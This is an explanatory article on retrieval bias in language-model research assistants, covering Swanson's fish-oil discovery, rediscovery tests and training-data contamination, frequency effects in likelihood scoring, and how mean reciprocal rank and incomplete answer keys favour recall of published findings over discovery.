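# Retrieval bias in large language models and how to test for it

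## What retrieval bias is and where it enters a research assistant

A large language model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it, including much of the published scientific literature. Scientists now use these models in research assistants, which are AI systems that propose, rank or test hypotheses. These systems usually produce a ranked list of hypotheses. A scientist with the time and money to follow up only a few starts at the top, so the order of the list matters about as much as its contents.

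Suppose a rheumatologist asks which dietary supplement might ease Raynaud's disease, a circulatory disorder that restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes. The assistant returns five candidates:

1. Fish oil
2. Vitamin C
3. Zinc
4. Ginger
5. An extract of a freshwater alga

A published clinical trial supports fish oil, while the algal extract is fictional. In the example, a few papers on animal feed report that the extract makes blood less viscous, but no paper mentions it together with Raynaud's disease. We also assume that the extract would work as well as fish oil and that the three supplements between them do nothing.

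A model that keeps producing lists like this one shows retrieval bias, a tendency to rank findings documented in its training data above equally good ones that are not. A finding is documented if someone published it where the model could have learned it in training. A single list is weak evidence of bias. Fish oil has been tested in a trial, and a careful doctor without a computer would also put it first. An evaluator needs many questions and an independent way of judging merit to tell whether the model still prefers documented findings when the candidates are equally good.

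Retrieval bias is a tendency, and a strong system can overcome it on a given question. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked Google's AI co-scientist how some drug-resistant bacteria arise. His team had already worked out an answer but had not published it. According to the BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years*, the co-scientist's top hypothesis matched the team's own. It also offered four others, including one that the team had never considered and then began to pursue.

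"Retrieval bias" has no standard meaning. In research on search engines, it usually refers to a search component that returns some documents too readily. Other work uses narrower terms. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025), for example, uses "recency bias" for a tilt towards newer documents when a language model reorders search results. *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) defines a "Retrieval Bias Index" for an agent's memory store, the log of past episodes that it consults before acting. The index measures how far the records the agent retrieves depart from a representative sample. For instance, an agent running a mobile network might retrieve records of quiet hours but miss the setting that failed during the last busy period. The skew in the fish-oil list can arise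 from the model's weights alone, without a search component or memory store.

### From question to report

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a current research assistant in enough detail to trace how it handles a question. The assistant divides its work among several specialized agents that run on the Gemini language model. These agents draw on parametric memory, which is what a model can reproduce from its weights without a search tool, and on external retrieval, in which a search component fetches documents and places them in the model's input.

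References that a model writes from memory are easy to confuse with search results because they can look the same. Adamidi, Chatzopoulos and Vergoulis (2026), in *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models*, discuss a study that asked ChatGPT and Bard to reproduce the reference lists of systematic reviews. Neither chatbot queried a database, so the scores measured overlap with a real list rather than the quality of a search.

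The process begins when a user types a few sentences with a goal and a preferred format, and perhaps attaches background papers, as a feature in Nature explains. Attachments bias the results because their contents go directly into the model's input. The wording probably matters too, since a question in the vocabulary of rheumatology will tend to bring up rheumatology from both the model's weights and the search engine.

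Bias can also enter through external retrieval. Co-Scientist searches the web and specialised databases such as ChEMBL (chemical compounds) and UniProt (proteins). Such searches mostly find what people have already recorded, and some tools also rank papers by their standing. For example, Adamidi and colleagues describe RefAI, which ranks papers by citations and journal impact as well as relevance. A few obscure papers on animal feed would rank low in such a tool.

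Differences in vocabulary between fields also make relevant work harder to find. *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (2026) compared methods for finding ideas in one field that could transfer to another. BM25, a standard keyword method, placed an average of 11% of the relevant items in its top five results, while a language model that reordered candidates placed 77% there. Keyword search can therefore miss the algal extract before any model has judged it, and a language model inside the search step can partly correct this. Parametric memory can also affect this step, because in tools such as RefAI a language model writes the search terms.

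A generation agent then proposes hypotheses from the fetched papers and from its weights. Parametric memory has its most direct influence at this step. The training text mentions fish oil together with Raynaud's disease, but never the alga. If the extract is not among the first hypotheses, a later ranking step cannot promote it. Co-Scientist includes a partial safeguard, a "proximity agent" that groups similar hypotheses so the system explores a wider range.

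A "reflection agent" then reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty. A "ranking agent" runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs through simulated debates, and the results feed an Elo rating, the scoring method used in competitive chess. According to Google DeepMind, most of the system's computation goes into verification, including cross-checking claims against literature and data. This is a sensible protection against invented facts, but it also favours documented findings, because a published trial is easy to verify, while the checker finds only fragmentary evidence for a link that nobody has written about. The novelty criterion has the opposite effect, and only testing, not a description of the architecture, can show which effect is stronger. An "evolution agent" also refines and combines the top-ranked ideas, so a small early advantage may grow from round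 to round.

In the last step, a "meta-review agent" writes the report. Reports can run to tens or hundreds of pages, according to the Nature feature, so a reader may never reach a hypothesis on page ninety. Yet the less familiar hypotheses can be the useful ones. Clare Bryant at the University of Cambridge gave Co-Scientist a summary of a grant proposal on flu in birds and humans. By Google DeepMind's account, the ranked list included some hypotheses she had already considered and some she had not, and the unfamiliar ones were the most thought-provoking.

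### Fish oil in 1986

The difficulty of telling a discovery from a good search predates language models and goes back to literature-based discovery, a field that looks for new hypotheses by connecting published papers. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, started the field in 1986 with the real version of the Raynaud's question.

Patients with Raynaud's disease tend to have viscous blood and platelets that clump together, as Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu (2019) recount in *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*. Separate papers reported that a fatty acid in fish oil reduces both the viscosity and the clumping. Swanson inferred from the two sets of findings that fish oil might help these patients. Swanson (1987) counted 25 articles central to the fish-oil side of the argument and 34 central to the Raynaud's side, and found no citations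 linking the two groups.

The pattern became known as the ABC model. One literature links A (fish oil) to B (blood viscosity), another links B to C (Raynaud's disease), and no paper links A to C. In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) offered such a chain only as a way to call attention to an association worth investigating, since A may affect B, and B may affect C, without A having any useful effect on C.

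In this case the inference held up fairly well. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah, 1989) describes a double-blind trial of 32 patients randomly assigned to fish oil or an olive-oil placebo. In a letter about the trial's first report, Swanson quoted the report's conclusion that fish oil may improve patients' tolerance of cold and delay blood-vessel spasms.

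### Repeating, combining and going beyond the literature

An assistant that answers "fish oil" today is repeating a published finding. Older systems also repeated known findings. Pyysalo, Baker and colleagues (2018) built *LION LBD*, a literature-based discovery system for cancer biology, and checked 50 of its suggested links by hand. They judged 17 to be potential new connections. The most common error by far was suggesting a link that experts already knew.

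In 1986, the same answer, "fish oil may help," combined pieces of published information that nobody had connected, as far as the printed record shows. The two cases differ in what was in print at the time and what the answerer had read.

Finally, some findings cannot be derived by combining earlier papers. In the 1950s, for example, theorists proposed elegant schemes for how DNA might specify proteins, but laboratory work in the 1960s showed that the actual genetic code was different.

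Most people would call the genetic code a discovery but not the repetition. Whether combination counts is disputed. In its favour, Davies (1989) argued in *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* that knowledge can be implicit in the literature without anyone knowing it, for example when nobody has drawn the conclusion that follows from two published premises. On this view, the person who draws it adds something. Elicit's *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025) explains that the philosopher Margaret Boden likewise counts unfamiliar pairings of known ideas as one of three types of creativity.

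The ease of joining concepts is a weaker objection than it first appears. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, pointed out that inferable associations are extraordinarily abundant and that the hard part is telling which are informative. In LION LBD, a single starting concept could yield as many as 137,522 indirect links. If almost anything can be joined to anything, picking out the one join worth a clinical trial is a real achievement, and a high place on a ranked list is supposed to represent that achievement.

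A harder problem is knowing whether a join took place. Swanson and Smalheiser conceded that nobody can tell whether someone has already thought of a link privately, so they relied on the absence of any printed evidence for it. Even that test is harder to apply to a language model, because its output would look the same whether or not it had processed a page that states the link outright. The bacterial case raises a related dispute, since Penadés himself has said that all the pieces of the answer were already in print.

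### How a discovery became a test

Later developers of literature-based discovery systems often tested whether their software could replicate known medical discoveries. Thilakaratne and colleagues reviewed 176 papers and found that this was by far the most common form of evaluation. The discoveries used most often were Swanson's fish oil link and his later link between magnesium and migraine.

A rediscovery test checks whether a system can reach a finding that people have already made. For example, the evaluator loads only records from before the discovery, enters "Raynaud's disease", and notes where fish oil ranks in the candidate list, the possible answers that the system must put in order. Measures such as mean reciprocal rank turn these ranks into a score, with higher places scoring better.

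The rankings varied widely. Wren's two ranking methods, run on records up to 2003, put fish oil 1,025th and 1,512th. On records from before 1986, the method in *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* put it between 45th and 141st, depending on the settings. Pyysalo and colleagues tried 48 combinations of scoring formulas on five other Swanson discoveries, and the median rank of the right answer ranged from 5 to 41,837. A developer who knows the answer in advance can keep adjusting the method until that answer ranks higher. Thilakaratne and colleagues warn of this and cite a system that replicated some of Swanson's discoveries but failed to replicate his link between arginine and the hormone somatomedin C. Wren objected more fundamentally that the test is based on the assumption that Swanson's route was the correct way to find relevant links.

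A date limit at least kept the answer from programs that counted words in a fixed set of records. But a language model may have learned the answer in training. The training cutoff of any current model, the date after which its training data is said to contain nothing, is decades after 1986, so the data can include Swanson's paper, the 1989 trial and the many articles that reuse both. Test answers in the training data, or text that gives them away, are called contamination. Fish oil is close to a worst case because its fame as a test has spread the answer. When Wren searched for papers that mentioned Raynaud's disease together with fish oil or its main fatty acids, he found five, three of which were about text mining.

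Giving the model only old papers does not solve this, because that limits external retrieval but does not change parametric memory, which holds what the model learned in training. Elicit, which makes AI tools for literature research, adds that there is no reliable way to make a trained model forget part of its data, and that academic groups cannot afford to train a new one on historical text.

The alternative is a held-out finding, a test answer that the model is believed not to have seen. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) used the bacterial question, whose answer had taken years of experiments to find and was still unpublished. They chose it because a new hypothesis can take decades to validate, whereas this question already had an answer to compare against. Even when an answer is unpublished, closely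 related findings can be in print, and a model may have seen those.

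## How a language model comes to favour published findings

What a model learned in training can affect how it ranks candidates even when nobody asks it to recall a paper. How this happens depends on how the developer gets the ranking. Developers commonly use one of four methods: they measure how likely each candidate is as text, have the model write a ranked list, have it compare candidates two at a time, or ask it to grade each one.

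### Four ways to get a ranking

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. To rank by likelihood, a developer gives it an opening such as "A supplement that eases Raynaud's disease is" and orders "fish oil", "zinc" and the other candidates from most to least probable. What the model remembers from training affects this method most directly, because each probability is an estimate of what would come next in text like the training data. The method requires access to the model's probabilities. GPT-4 did not offer this in 2023, so *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) had it write out an order instead.

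A model that writes a list may also have to generate the candidates, as Co-Scientist's generation agent does. In that case it draws each item from the same probabilities, so a common answer tends to appear early and a rare one may never appear. If the developer supplies the candidates, none can be left out in this way, but their starting order matters. In *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?*, the model sorts 100 passages using a sliding window. It orders the bottom 20, the window moves up ten places, and this repeats until the window reaches the top. A passage that starts in last place must finish in the top half of eight windows in a row to reach the final one.

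A language model that sorts search results usually receives them in the search engine's order, so bias in that order can remain after sorting. *RankZephyr* (Pradeep, Sharifymoghaddam and Lin, 2023) shuffled the starting order for one set of web searches, and GPT-3.5's ranking score fell from 75 to 60 out of 100. The paper's own model, trained partly on shuffled lists, lost less than two points.

In pairwise comparison, the model picks the better of two candidates and the developer counts the wins. Five candidates make 10 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so developers often run only some of the comparisons. Co-Scientist's tournament is a version of this method. What the model remembers affects its arguments, since it can cite the fish-oil trial but has no such study to cite for the algal extract.

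A model that grades candidates scores them one at a time. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues, 2025) describes a common form in which the model answers whether a document is relevant. A "yes" scores one plus the probability of "yes", and a "no" scores one minus the probability of "no", so a "yes" at 60% scores 1.6 and a "no" at 60% scores 0.4. The candidates' starting order does not affect these scores. But the prompt contains no other candidate for comparison, so the grade depends heavily on what the model can recall about this one.

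A language model's memory can distort its judgement even when the task makes that memory irrelevant. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) gave models pairs of statements and asked whether one followed from the other, which should depend only on the relation between the two. The models relied too much on whether they had the statement in memory, a tendency the study calls attestation bias. They also relied on how common the statements were, tending to accept an inference from a rarer statement to a more common one. A model with either bias can still score well if the bias happens to favour the test's right answers.

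### The arithmetic of frequency

For likelihood scoring, the advantage of a well-known candidate follows from a short derivation. Let p(c | q) be the probability of candidate c after question q, and let p(c) be its probability with no question in front of it. The definition of conditional probability gives

p(c | q) = p(c, q) / p(q)

where p(c, q) is the probability that both occur together. Multiplying and dividing the right-hand side by p(c), and then taking logarithms to base 2, gives

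log₂ p(c | q) = log₂ p(c) + association(q, c)

with

association(q, c) = log₂ [ p(c, q) / (p(c) p(q)) ]

The association, called pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how much more often the candidate and the question occur together than chance would predict. It is zero when the two are unrelated and rises by one bit each time the ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence doubles. The term log₂ p(c) depends only on how often the candidate's name appears in text, whatever the question.

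Suppose that fish oil and the algal extract each have an association of 5 bits with Raynaud's disease, but the training text names fish oil 100 times as often. If p(c) is one in ten thousand for fish oil and one in a million for the extract, their scores are about −8.3 and −14.9 bits. The difference is log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, and it would be the same for any association the two shared. To match fish oil's score, the extract would need an association about 6.6 bits higher than fish oil's.

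A famous candidate can lose some of this lead if it has several names. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that different wordings of the same answer, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a fixed amount of probability. If a model split the probability for fish oil evenly among four names, including "fish oil" and "omega-3", each name would lose 2 bits, but "fish oil" would still be 4.6 bits ahead.

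The obvious correction is to subtract log₂ p(c), which leaves only the association, so the two supplements tie. Holtzman and colleagues proposed a refinement that adjusts for how likely each option is in the context of the task. In the supplement example, this would mean measuring p(c) after a general opening such as "A supplement that improves health is". This refinement gave consistent gains on various multiple-choice tests with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models.

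However, subtracting the whole term can push rare candidates too high. In a hypothetical collection of a million documents, 1,000 mention Raynaud's disease. Fish oil appears in 10,000 documents, and 200 of those mention the disease. Chance alone would produce about 10, so the ratio is 20 and the association is 4.3 bits. A brand of hand cream appears in only one document, a case report about a patient with Raynaud's. Chance alone would produce an average of 0.001, so the ratio is 1,000 and the association is 10 bits. The hand cream therefore ranks well above fish oil because of a single coincidence.

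Language models estimate these probabilities instead of counting documents, but the same problem arises because a model has little text from which to estimate the probability of a rare name. If its estimate of p(c) is eight times too low, the corrected score is 3 bits too high. A developer can compromise by subtracting only part of the term, though the equation does not determine what fraction to subtract. Subtracting half puts fish oil one bit ahead of the hand cream, but it also restores a 3.3-bit lead for fish oil over the equally good algal extract.

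This arithmetic is exact only for likelihood scoring. It is approximately right for the first item of a freely written list. No formula gives the size of the advantage in comparisons and grades, so an evaluator has to measure it.

### Words that appear together

The derivation treats frequency and association as separate quantities. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested how well simple counts could identify correct facts. For facts such as the capital of Canada, they counted how often the subject and each possible answer appeared in the same document in the Pile, a public collection of training text. They then ranked the answers by this count, without using a language model. When they limited the choices to answers that fit the type of question, this ranking gave the right answer for about 60% of the facts. That matched the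 accuracy of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters trained on the same text.

GPT-J's mistakes often followed the counts too. In 38% of them, the model preferred a word that appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did. The share was 95% for facts whose subject and answer never appeared together. For example, the model named Google as the owner of Bell Labs. Google appeared with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents, while the right answer, Nokia, appeared with it in 1,744.

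A correlation of this kind could also arise if questions about rarely mentioned facts were harder. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They counted the training documents that contained both the main subject of a trivia question and its answer. As the count rose from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of BLOOM, a large open model of the time, rose from 25% to above 55%. On a second set of questions, people who could see the background text answered most accurately where the count was lowest, so those questions were not harder in themselves.

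The researchers then trained a smaller model twice, once on a full collection of web text and once without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Removing the documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that had many relevant documents in the full collection. This is good evidence that repetition in training improves recall, at least for trivia.

Their comparison of five training collections from different sources found that largely the same facts had many documents in each, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Two models from different companies may therefore favour the same well-known answers, which would limit how well one could correct the other. Agreement between them is weak evidence that an answer is good.

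Most scientific findings are obscure compared with the facts in trivia questions. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) sorted subjects by popularity and found that models' accuracy declined as the subjects became less popular. GPT-4 correctly answered only 16% of questions about even the most popular academic subjects. Models have improved a great deal since, so that figure is outdated, but less popular subjects are probably still harder for them, though by a smaller margin.

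The pull towards common answers may weaken as models improve. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) tested whether models could match concepts with their identification codes in ontologies, which are standardised catalogues of terms. Accuracy again rose with the number of web pages that contained both the concept and its code. When Pythia-12B and Gemini 1.5 Flash were wrong, they tended to give codes that are common on the web, but GPT-4's errors did not show this tendency. A strong model may therefore fail to recall a rare fact without substituting a well-known one.

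Weak recall would matter less if a model could infer a missing link from facts it has, as the algal extract requires. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, studied a similar task with invented facts. They trained Llama 3 8B on statements that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion, with ten wordings for each fact. The model then correctly answered every question that required one fact, such as which animal Copperton is famous for. Accuracy fell to 38.8% on questions that required both facts, such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for.

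The model had mostly learned which words occur together. It was nearly as likely to put "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is". The researchers then rewrote the training text so that it conveyed each fact only indirectly and correct pairs of names no longer appeared together more often than incorrect ones. Accuracy on the two-step questions rose to 92.5%. The failure therefore came from both the model and the form of the original text, which stated facts plainly, as scientific papers usually do.

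This gives documented findings a second advantage. A model can produce "fish oil" from a link stated outright in its training text, but it must join two links to produce the algal extract. The experiment used small sets of new facts and models of up to 70 billion parameters, so we cannot infer from it how often a current research assistant fails at the same step.

### References and coauthors

Studies that test a model's memory of scholarly work come closer to what a research assistant does. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) hid the 3,066 references in 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4, without a search tool, to suggest a work for each citation in the text. The papers went online after the model's training cutoff, so it could not repeat their bibliographies from memory.

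Over five runs, about 64% of the suggestions were real publications. Their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the papers' own references. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for publication year, title length, number of authors and venue. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 showed the same pattern.

Some of the citation gap could arise because invented references have no citations to count, and GPT-4 tended to invent references where the original paper had cited less prominent work. But when the researchers compared only the real suggestions with the works they replaced, the difference in median citations was still 1,257.

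Several papers can often support the same sentence, and the most famous may serve the reader as well as any. The experiment shows that GPT-4 strongly favours highly cited papers, more so than human authors do. Retrieval bias also requires that the papers GPT-4 passed over were equally good. This is harder to establish, and the experiment does not show it.

Asking for a researcher's coauthors avoids this problem because the question has a factual answer. In *Remembering Unequally*, Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025) selected 1,596 researchers from ten disciplines and eight world regions, half of them highly cited and half much less so. They asked DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and Mixtral 8x7B to name each person's coauthors without searching the web. They measured the share of known coauthors whose last names the model produced, with some allowance for spelling.

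All three models scored higher on the highly cited researchers. The study's explanation is that reference lists repeat the names on a famous paper, so the model often sees them together. But there was no significant gap in clinical medicine, the field of the fish-oil example, or for sub-Saharan Africa with DeepSeek R1 and North Africa with Mixtral. An evaluator therefore cannot apply the size of the bias in one field to another.

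The most direct test of whether language models remember famous papers better showed only a weak link. Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *LLM-Metrics*, gave 17 models multiple-choice questions about the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. They combined the models' scores for each paper and compared the result with the paper's later citation count. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.1495 overall, 0.056 for the 2023 papers and 0.188 for the 2024 papers.

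Shen and colleagues present this as evidence that memory contains information about a paper's impact. The correlation is statistically significant but small. Its square is about 0.02, which means the two rankings share only about 2% of their variation. If memory followed fame as closely as the reference study suggests, this figure would probably be much higher.

Several things could explain the difference. The models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the papers had been out for less than two years when training ended, so even the successful ones had had little time to spread through the training text. Some questions may also have measured memory poorly. The sample title question includes the title that the model is supposed to identify, so a model could answer it by matching words. The tasks also differ. A model choosing among four or five options has a fair chance of picking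 an obscure paper, while a model writing a reference from scratch tends to produce the most probable one, so a modest difference in memory could become a large difference in output.

Even so, the result is a reason not to use citation counts to estimate what a model has retained. A given model may have retained little of a highly cited paper, and an uncited paper may have circulated widely on blogs and project pages.

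### Search models and new questions

A search component can develop a similar preference without storing any facts. Many modern search models turn the query and each document into lists of numbers, then return the documents whose lists are closest to the query's. Developers train these models on examples that people have marked as relevant, and people mark only a small part of any collection. Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, asked whether the models learn which kinds of document people tend to mark, regardless of the query.

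Researchers first created an artificial bias by adding a meaningless marker to 90% of the relevant documents in a training set and 10% of the others. In the test set, half of the relevant documents carried the marker. Search models trained on the skewed data had more trouble finding the relevant documents without it, while BM25, which does not learn from such examples, was unaffected. Because the researchers planted the bias themselves, this is causal evidence that a search model can learn a preference unrelated to relevance.

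The researchers then looked for natural preferences in three widely used search models. Across the test collections, the documents that people had marked as relevant tended to be complete, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics, while niche or fragmentary texts tended to go unmarked. The search models generally found the summaries more easily. This gap remained when the researchers matched Wikipedia paragraphs on other features, and it was much smaller for BM25. They describe this part of the evidence as an association because other differences between the documents could contribute.

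The evidence is less clear for scientific text. On two scientific collections, the favoured type was barely distinguishable from the rest. On a third, made up of scientific abstracts, the models seemed to favour clinical and health studies over technical, mathematical ones, but the description separated the two groups only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This preference might disadvantage a paper on animal feed, but the study does not establish this.

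If memory drove rankings in general, models should do badly on questions newer than their training data. To test this, Abdallah and colleagues built FutureQueryEval, a set of 148 queries about events after April 2025. They tried 22 methods for reordering search results and reported scores 5–15% lower than on older tests. Methods that sort a whole list lost 8% on average, those that grade documents one at a time lost 12%, and those that compare pairs lost 15%.

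The drop is hard to interpret because the old and new tests contain different queries and documents. BM25 cannot have memorised the answers, yet its score is also 8% lower on FutureQueryEval than on DL19, a standard set of web searches from 2019. A fairer measure is how much a model improves on BM25 within the same test.

The table does this for RankZephyr, the model that Pradeep and colleagues trained on shuffled lists. NovelEval, from *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?*, has 21 questions about events after GPT-4's release, with 20 passages for each. BEIR is a collection of older tests on varied subjects. The scores are nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a system places relevant passages near the top of its first ten.

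| Test | BM25 | RankZephyr | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL19, older web searches | 50.58 | 74.22 | 23.64 |
| BEIR, average of eight older sets | 43.42 | 50.23 | 6.81 |
| NovelEval, new in 2023 | 55.77 | 89.34 | 33.57 |
| FutureQueryEval, new in 2025 | 46.42 | 62.65 | 16.23 |

RankZephyr's gain on FutureQueryEval is smaller than its gain on DL19 but more than twice its gain on BEIR. Its largest gain is on NovelEval, although that test has only 21 questions and its passages came from Google, which had already done much of the selection. GPT-4 also scored higher on NovelEval (90.45) than on DL19 (75.59). These results show no collapse on unfamiliar questions, and other differences between the tests seem to matter more than their dates.

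Ranking passages is also easier than ranking hypotheses. One question in NovelEval asks which film won the Palme d'Or in 2023, and the model doesn't need to remember the winner because a relevant passage names it. No passage states that the algal extract helps with Raynaud's disease, so the model has to judge the idea partly from what is already stored in its weights. Good results on new search queries therefore suggest that supplying evidence in the input reduces the need for memory, as Kandpal and colleagues found for trivia when a search component fetched a relevant document. But these results are weak evidence of how a model ranks ideas for which no such document exists.

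### When the documented answer deserves its place

Much of this is arguably sensible behaviour. Published findings have usually been through some testing, and most untested combinations of ideas are wrong, so a ranking that ignored this would be worse. Valentini and colleagues make a similar point about search models, whose learned preferences also rank badly formatted commercial pages lower, and those pages would rarely help anyone.

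The reply is largely right for a doctor choosing a treatment. If 60% of supplements with a favourable trial work, compared with 2% of those suggested only by a chain of papers, the doctor should first try those with a favourable trial.

A scientist looking for new treatments would learn little from confirming fish oil again, but testing 50 undocumented candidates, each with a 2% chance of working, would yield one new treatment on average. If documented findings fill the top of the list, the scientist may never reach those candidates. An order that suits clinicians can therefore be wrong for scientists, so a developer has to decide which group the assistant serves.

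The reply also relies on the assumption that frequent mention reflects strong evidence, which is not always true. One trial supports fish oil equally well whether two articles mention the trial or two hundred, but each mention adds to the model's exposure to the finding. Every mention contributes to log₂ p(c) in the equation for likelihood scoring, including those that contain no medical evidence, such as the text-mining papers that reuse Swanson's example.

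Finally, the reply justifies ranking a documented finding higher only when documentation makes the finding more likely to be true, so it does not justify the 6.6-bit lead in the worked example, where the two supplements were equally good by assumption.

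## What mean reciprocal rank counts and why it rewards recall

Clinicians and scientists may want different things from the same assistant, so developers need to test how well it ranks both documented and undisclosed findings. Many ranking tests use a single score, the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A system's MRR can rise because it recalls published answers better, even while it gets worse at ranking new ones.

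### From ranks to a score

For each query, the evaluator finds the first correct answer in the system's list and divides one by its rank. First place scores 1, second place 1/2 and tenth place 1/10. MRR is the average over all N queries:

MRR = (1/N) × (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N)

where rᵢ is the rank of the first correct answer to query i. A query scores 0 if the list contains no correct answer.

An early use of MRR was at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of search evaluations. TREC's *Question Answering Track* describes a task in which systems received 200 short factual questions and returned up to five ranked answers to each. TREC's *QA Track Scoring Metric* defines MRR as above. The measure suited the task because a person with a factual question usually needs only one correct answer. MRR has since been used in tests of research assistants, including IDRBench,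 a benchmark for interdisciplinary research.

A list of hypotheses is different from a list of answers to a factual question, and three features of MRR then become a problem.

MRR counts only the first correct answer. Suppose the answer key for the Raynaud's question contains both fish oil and the algal extract. A system that ranks fish oil first scores 1 whether it ranks the extract 2nd or 5,000th. If an evaluator puts a documented finding and a held-out finding in the same key, a system can therefore score 1 by recalling the documented one, and the evaluator can't tell from the score where it ranked the held-out one.

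The top ranks also dominate the score. Moving an answer from 2nd place to 1st adds 0.50, slightly more than moving it from 50th to 2nd (0.48). Moving it from 1,000th to 50th adds only 0.019. *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Moon, Kang and Ko, 2026) gives an example with three queries. One model ranks the correct answers 1st, 2nd and 50th, and another 2nd, 2nd and 5th. The first model has the higher MRR (0.51 against 0.40), but only the second places all three answers in its top five. A laboratory that can test five candidates would do better with the second model.

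The answer key of a rediscovery test contains only findings that people have already made and usually published by the time of marking. MRR counts every other candidate as wrong, including true ones that nobody has tested.

### How recall can outscore discovery

Suppose a test has 100 queries. The answers to 80 are documented findings, and the answers to the other 20 are held-out findings. System A ranks every documented answer 1st and every held-out answer 50th. System B ranks every answer 2nd. Their scores are

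A: (80 × 1 + 20 × 1/50) / 100 = 0.804

B: (100 × 1/2) / 100 = 0.500

| | Documented (80 queries) | Held-out (20 queries) | All 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.804 |
| System B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |

A wins easily, but a scientist who read the top ten hypotheses for each held-out query would always find the right answer with B and never with A.

The winner depends on the mix of queries. If a share d of the queries have documented answers, A's score is

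d + 0.02 × (1 − d) = 0.02 + 0.98d

while B's is always 0.50. A therefore wins whenever d is greater than 0.48/0.98, or about 49%. An evaluator who collects findings without checking their dates will probably end up well above that share, because most of the literature is older than the training cutoff of a current model.

Weighting the two groups equally still puts A slightly ahead, at (1.00 + 0.02)/2 = 0.51 to B's 0.50, because A leads by 0.50 on the documented queries and trails by only 0.48 on the held-out ones. The evaluator should instead report the two groups separately, so that a clinician can choose A and a scientist can choose B.

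Another option is to average the ranks themselves. A's mean rank is 10.8 and B's is 2, so B wins. But one bad result can raise a mean rank sharply. If B ranked a single answer 10,000th, its mean rank would rise to about 102, and A would win again.

Separate scores have limits too. With only 20 held-out queries, one lucky first place would raise A's held-out score from 0.02 to 0.069. The gap between A's two scores also doesn't directly measure retrieval bias, because the held-out queries may be harder. Comparing A with B on the same held-out queries is safer, if neither system has seen the answers.

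### True answers missing from the key

The example assumed that the key contained every correct answer. Suppose instead that the key for the Raynaud's question contains only fish oil. One assistant ranks three undocumented supplements first, all of which would work, and puts fish oil fourth, so it scores 1/4, or 0.25. Another puts fish oil first, followed by three supplements that do nothing, and scores 1.0. The second assistant scores four times as high, even though it offered only one useful idea and the first offered four.

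How often this happens with hypotheses is hard to measure, because someone would have to test the unlisted ones. It is easier in web search, where people can read and judge the unlisted answers. In *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021) did this with MS MARCO, a large set of questions from Bing's search logs. Of its 6,980 development questions, 94% have only one passage marked as correct.

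The researchers compared a ranking system's top passage with the marked passage. For each of the 5,112 questions where the two differed, a crowdworker saw both and chose the one that answered the question better. The workers preferred the system's passage 58.6% of the time. As a check, when the system's top passage was the marked one, the researchers had workers compare it with the system's second choice. Workers preferred the marked passage 65.7% of the time, so their judgements were noisy but not random.

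The researchers then built a new key for 500 of the questions. They pooled the marked passages with the top passages from a group of mostly leading systems, had workers compare them in pairs, and made the winner the new correct answer. A ranking that always put the originally marked passage first would score 1 on the old key but only 0.332 on the new one, where the ten leading systems in the study scored between about 0.50 and 0.58. The order of those systems also changed, and the one in third place on the old key moved to first.

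The comparison somewhat favours the real systems, because the candidates for the new key came from their own top passages. Even so, the result shows that MRR can understate how good a system is, and that an incomplete key can put good systems in the wrong order.

An incomplete answer key is probably harder to fix for scientific hypotheses. The 4,210 comparisons behind the new key cost Arabzadeh and colleagues $1,022, including pilot tests, but a laboratory may need months to find out whether one supplement works. The gaps are also systematic, because a key compiled from publications leaves out the undocumented findings that a discovery test is meant to reward.

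Researchers who work with knowledge graphs have a partial solution. A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple made up of two entities and the relation between them, such as (fish oil, treats, Raynaud's disease). To test a model, the evaluator hides one entity and has the model rank all the candidates to fill the gap. Before calculating the rank, the evaluator removes any other candidates that the graph already records as correct, so they cannot push the hidden entity down the list.

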